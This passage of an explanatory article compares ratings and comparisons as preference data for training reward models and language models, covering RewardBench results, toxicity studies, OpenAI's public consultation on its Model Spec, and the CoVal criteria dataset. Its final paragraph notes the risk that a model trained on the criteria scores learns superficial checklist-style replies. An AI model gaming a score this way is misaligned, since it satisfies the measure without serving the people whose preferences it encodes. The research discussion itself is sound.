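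L = −m · log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one "much better" answer counts as much as three identical "slightly better" answers. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right reply on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
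| Comparisons, larger gap for stronger preferences | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well when the comparisons included strength of preference and the loss function used it well. A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1%, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information people gave.

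RewardBench tests comparisons, which makes the result for the model trained on ratings more impressive. If tests always strongly favored their own format, that model should have clearly lost. However, Wang and colleagues report that turning ratings into comparisons gave relatively poor results in early experiments. They suspect that people approach a reply differently when rating it than when comparing it with another, and that using the same loss function can't fully make up for this difference.

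The two kinds of reward model also produce different kinds of score. The one trained on ratings usually gives scores between 0 and 4, and each level has a meaning, such as "perfectly helpful" for 4. The best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which make sense only relative to other replies to the same prompt. A developer who wants a chatbot to decline to answer whenever no reply is good enough needs scores with fixed meanings.

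### How much reaches the finished model

Wang and colleagues also trained language models on this data, and strength of preference made almost no difference to the models' scores on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of a reference model. They trained the first three versions with DPO and the others with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE.

| Training | Arena-Hard score |
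|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.7 |
| DPO, strength ignored | 52.8 |
| DPO, larger gap for stronger preferences | 52.6 |
| DPO, loss multiplied by strength | 52.9 |
| PPO with the best reward model | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE with the best reward model | 85.0 |

The three DPO versions score well within each other's margins of error, which are nearly 3 points. PPO and REINFORCE learned from the same human answers through the same reward model, but their scores differ by 26 points. A developer's choice of training algorithm could easily affect the score more than the choice of format. Whitfill and Slocum found larger benefits, but they used dollar values instead of three grades, and their tests often took strength into account.

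The data is also weak evidence about contested values, because the annotators were judging helpfulness and the researchers removed the cases where annotators disagreed most. The researchers dropped the 10% of tasks with widely scattered answers, then 22% of the rest, where preferences averaged out to about zero. This filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but in a public consultation it would remove many of the questions that need an answer, often including those that split people 51 to 49.

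*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and kept ties. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each type of painting. They agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them, scoring 0.795 versus 0.697 on a measure where 1 means that all the experts produce the same order. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when both formats had the same number of judgments.

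They then took a model that can read images, trained it on its own judgments of other paintings, and measured how well its ranking matched the experts'.

| Training data | Rank correlation with the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.504 |
| The model's own ratings | 0.557 |
| Majority results of its own comparisons | 0.628 |
| Its comparisons, converted to scores from 1 to 5 | 0.709 |

The model learned a better order from the majority results of comparisons than from ratings, but its scores then bunched near the top of the scale. Converting the comparisons into scores spread the model's scores out again. The test somewhat favors comparisons, because the order of the experts' reference scores came from comparisons and ratings were used only to set the scale. Zhao and colleagues also studied expertise more than values, so the higher agreement here probably means less noise.

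### Coarser scales and disagreement

In a study closer to a public consultation, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 ordinary people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts involving gender (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, 2026). Each person rated five replies for several qualities, including toxicity, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An unfiltered open model had written the replies, so some were quite offensive. On average, three people rated each reply, and about 85% of the time they disagreed.

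Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven models, with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They varied how finely they recorded the ratings and how they combined ratings from people who disagreed. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the results.

| Scale | Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Five points | Every rating kept | 0.242 |
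| Three points | Every rating kept | 0.225 |
| Two points | Every rating kept, except neutral ones | 0.198 |
| Five points | Average rating | 0.229 |
| Five points | Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Five points | First person's rating | 0.146 |
| Five points | Only replies that everyone rated the same | 0.039 |

Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than training on two-point ratings. But everyone had answered on the five-point scale, and the researchers merged those answers to make the coarser versions. The result therefore shows what developers can lose by simplifying answers they already have, but not how people would have answered a yes-or-no question. The two-point version also had less data because the researchers dropped the neutral answers. A real yes-or-no question would have made the people who gave those answers choose.

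How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the scale. The reductions differ by 0.044 between the finest and coarsest scales, but by 0.203 between keeping every rating and keeping only unanimous ones. Some of the second difference comes from having less data, since everyone agreed on only about 15% of the replies. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer because both reduce each reply's ratings to a single answer, and averaging still did considerably better. One person's strong objection can shift an average without changing the majority vote.

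The choice of scale affected toxicity about as much as the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a slightly smaller gap than the one between models trained on five-point and two-point scales.

Ali and colleagues count a larger reduction in toxicity as a better result, which is reasonable for a safety test but doesn't measure how well a model represents the people who answered. Men in this study rated the replies as less toxic than women did, so a model that followed the men's ratings faithfully might score worse. Similarly, majority voting may have done badly because it accurately followed a fairly tolerant majority. Testing this would require asking the respondents what they thought of the finished models.

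### OpenAI's consultation

OpenAI has collected rankings and ratings from the same people and used them to revise its written rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For every prompt, they ranked four possible replies, explained their choice, rated some criteria for a good reply, and could add their own. One reply came from GPT-4o, and the researchers generated the other three to reflect different opinions about the best answer.

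A reasoning model read OpenAI's Model Spec and ranked the same four replies as the participants, based on what the Spec seemed to require. Participants did not have to read the Spec. They agreed with the model about 80% of the time and disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The model might therefore sometimes have agreed with the public regardless of the Spec's wording, so the 80% figure isn't a pure measure of support for the Spec.

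OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations, suggested new wording, and kept the wording that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the public's. This treats the Spec rather like a reward model, since its text is adjusted to predict people's rankings. In the second, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes, and a model checked whether people's explanations supported them. For example, the researcher noticed that people would want an assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

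People's rankings of four replies could show where they disagreed with the Spec, but not which rule they would change. OpenAI needed their explanations to work that out, and it never asked the participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. In the consultation behind Anthropic's public constitution, people voted on the statements themselves, though not on the final wording.

The public's answers influenced the Spec, but no aggregation rule determined the outcome. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals for its next version, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or because they weren't feasible. Its internal reviewers considered risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh. For example, someone judging one political reply may see no harm in it, but the company also has to consider millions of such replies being used for manipulation. OpenAI also says it is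 less likely to adopt changes to the most basic rules.

### Criteria rated from −10 to 10

OpenAI later released the criteria from this consultation as a dataset. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) kept 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria after removing unclear or irrelevant ones. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether a participant wanted a reply to meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size shows how much they cared. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted arguments on both sides and, on average, opposed a one-sided answer.

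To score a reply, Hitzig and colleagues add up a number for each criterion that the reply meets:

score = Σ m · n^(1/4)

Here m is the criterion's average rating and n is the number of people who rated it. A reply's final score is its total divided by the highest score a reply could get. Because of the fourth root, sixteen times as many raters only double a criterion's weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 6, it adds 6 × 2 = 12 points. A criterion that a participant wrote herself has only one rater, its author, so it adds 10 points if she rates it 10. This protects unusual concerns but also rewards people who exaggerate their ratings.

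Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the raters give a criterion 10 and the other half −10, the ratings average to 0 and the criterion adds nothing, just like one nobody cares about. The full dataset keeps the conflicting criteria, so developers can still look for such splits. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt and weights them equally. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

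In a test of the scores, 982 people, including 297 who hadn't taken part before, ranked three replies to each of a set of prompts. One was the reply the original participants had ranked highest. The others were rewrites of it, one guided by the criteria and one aimed only at general improvement.

| Test | Full set of criteria | Short set |
|---|---|---|
| Matches one person's choice between two new replies | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
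| Matches the crowd's order of two new replies | 75% | 76% |
| Matches the crowd's order of two original replies | 61% | 58% |

The scores predict the crowd's combined ranking better than they predict individual rankings because people's differences partly cancel out when their rankings are combined. The lower figures in the last row are surprising, since the participants wrote their criteria after seeing those replies. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of replies were too different for a simple comparison. Still, a reader who saw only the 75% figure would be too confident about how well the method works.

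The short set of four criteria predicted people's rankings about as well as the full set, even though it ignores how strongly people felt after those four are chosen. Strength of preference seems to have been most useful for deciding which criteria to include. Exact weights added little, at least for these replies.

The test also compares two formats that can disagree even when everyone answers honestly. Hitzig and colleagues obtained the crowd's order by averaging each reply's position in people's rankings, which gives the same order as the Borda count. Suppose the 100 people in the 51–49 example rate the criterion "gives its own opinion". The 51 rate it −4 and the 49 rate it 10, in line with how strongly each group prefers one option to the other. The average is 2.86, so the score ranks an assistant that states its opinion (B) above one that declines (A). The same people's rankings put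 A above B, so the test would count the score as wrong.

Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare existing models, not to train a new one. Several GPT-5 models met, on average, at least half of the criteria in the short set, and the researchers could see which criteria each model missed. They warn that a model trained to raise its score might learn to write long, checklist-style replies that meet the criteria only superficially.
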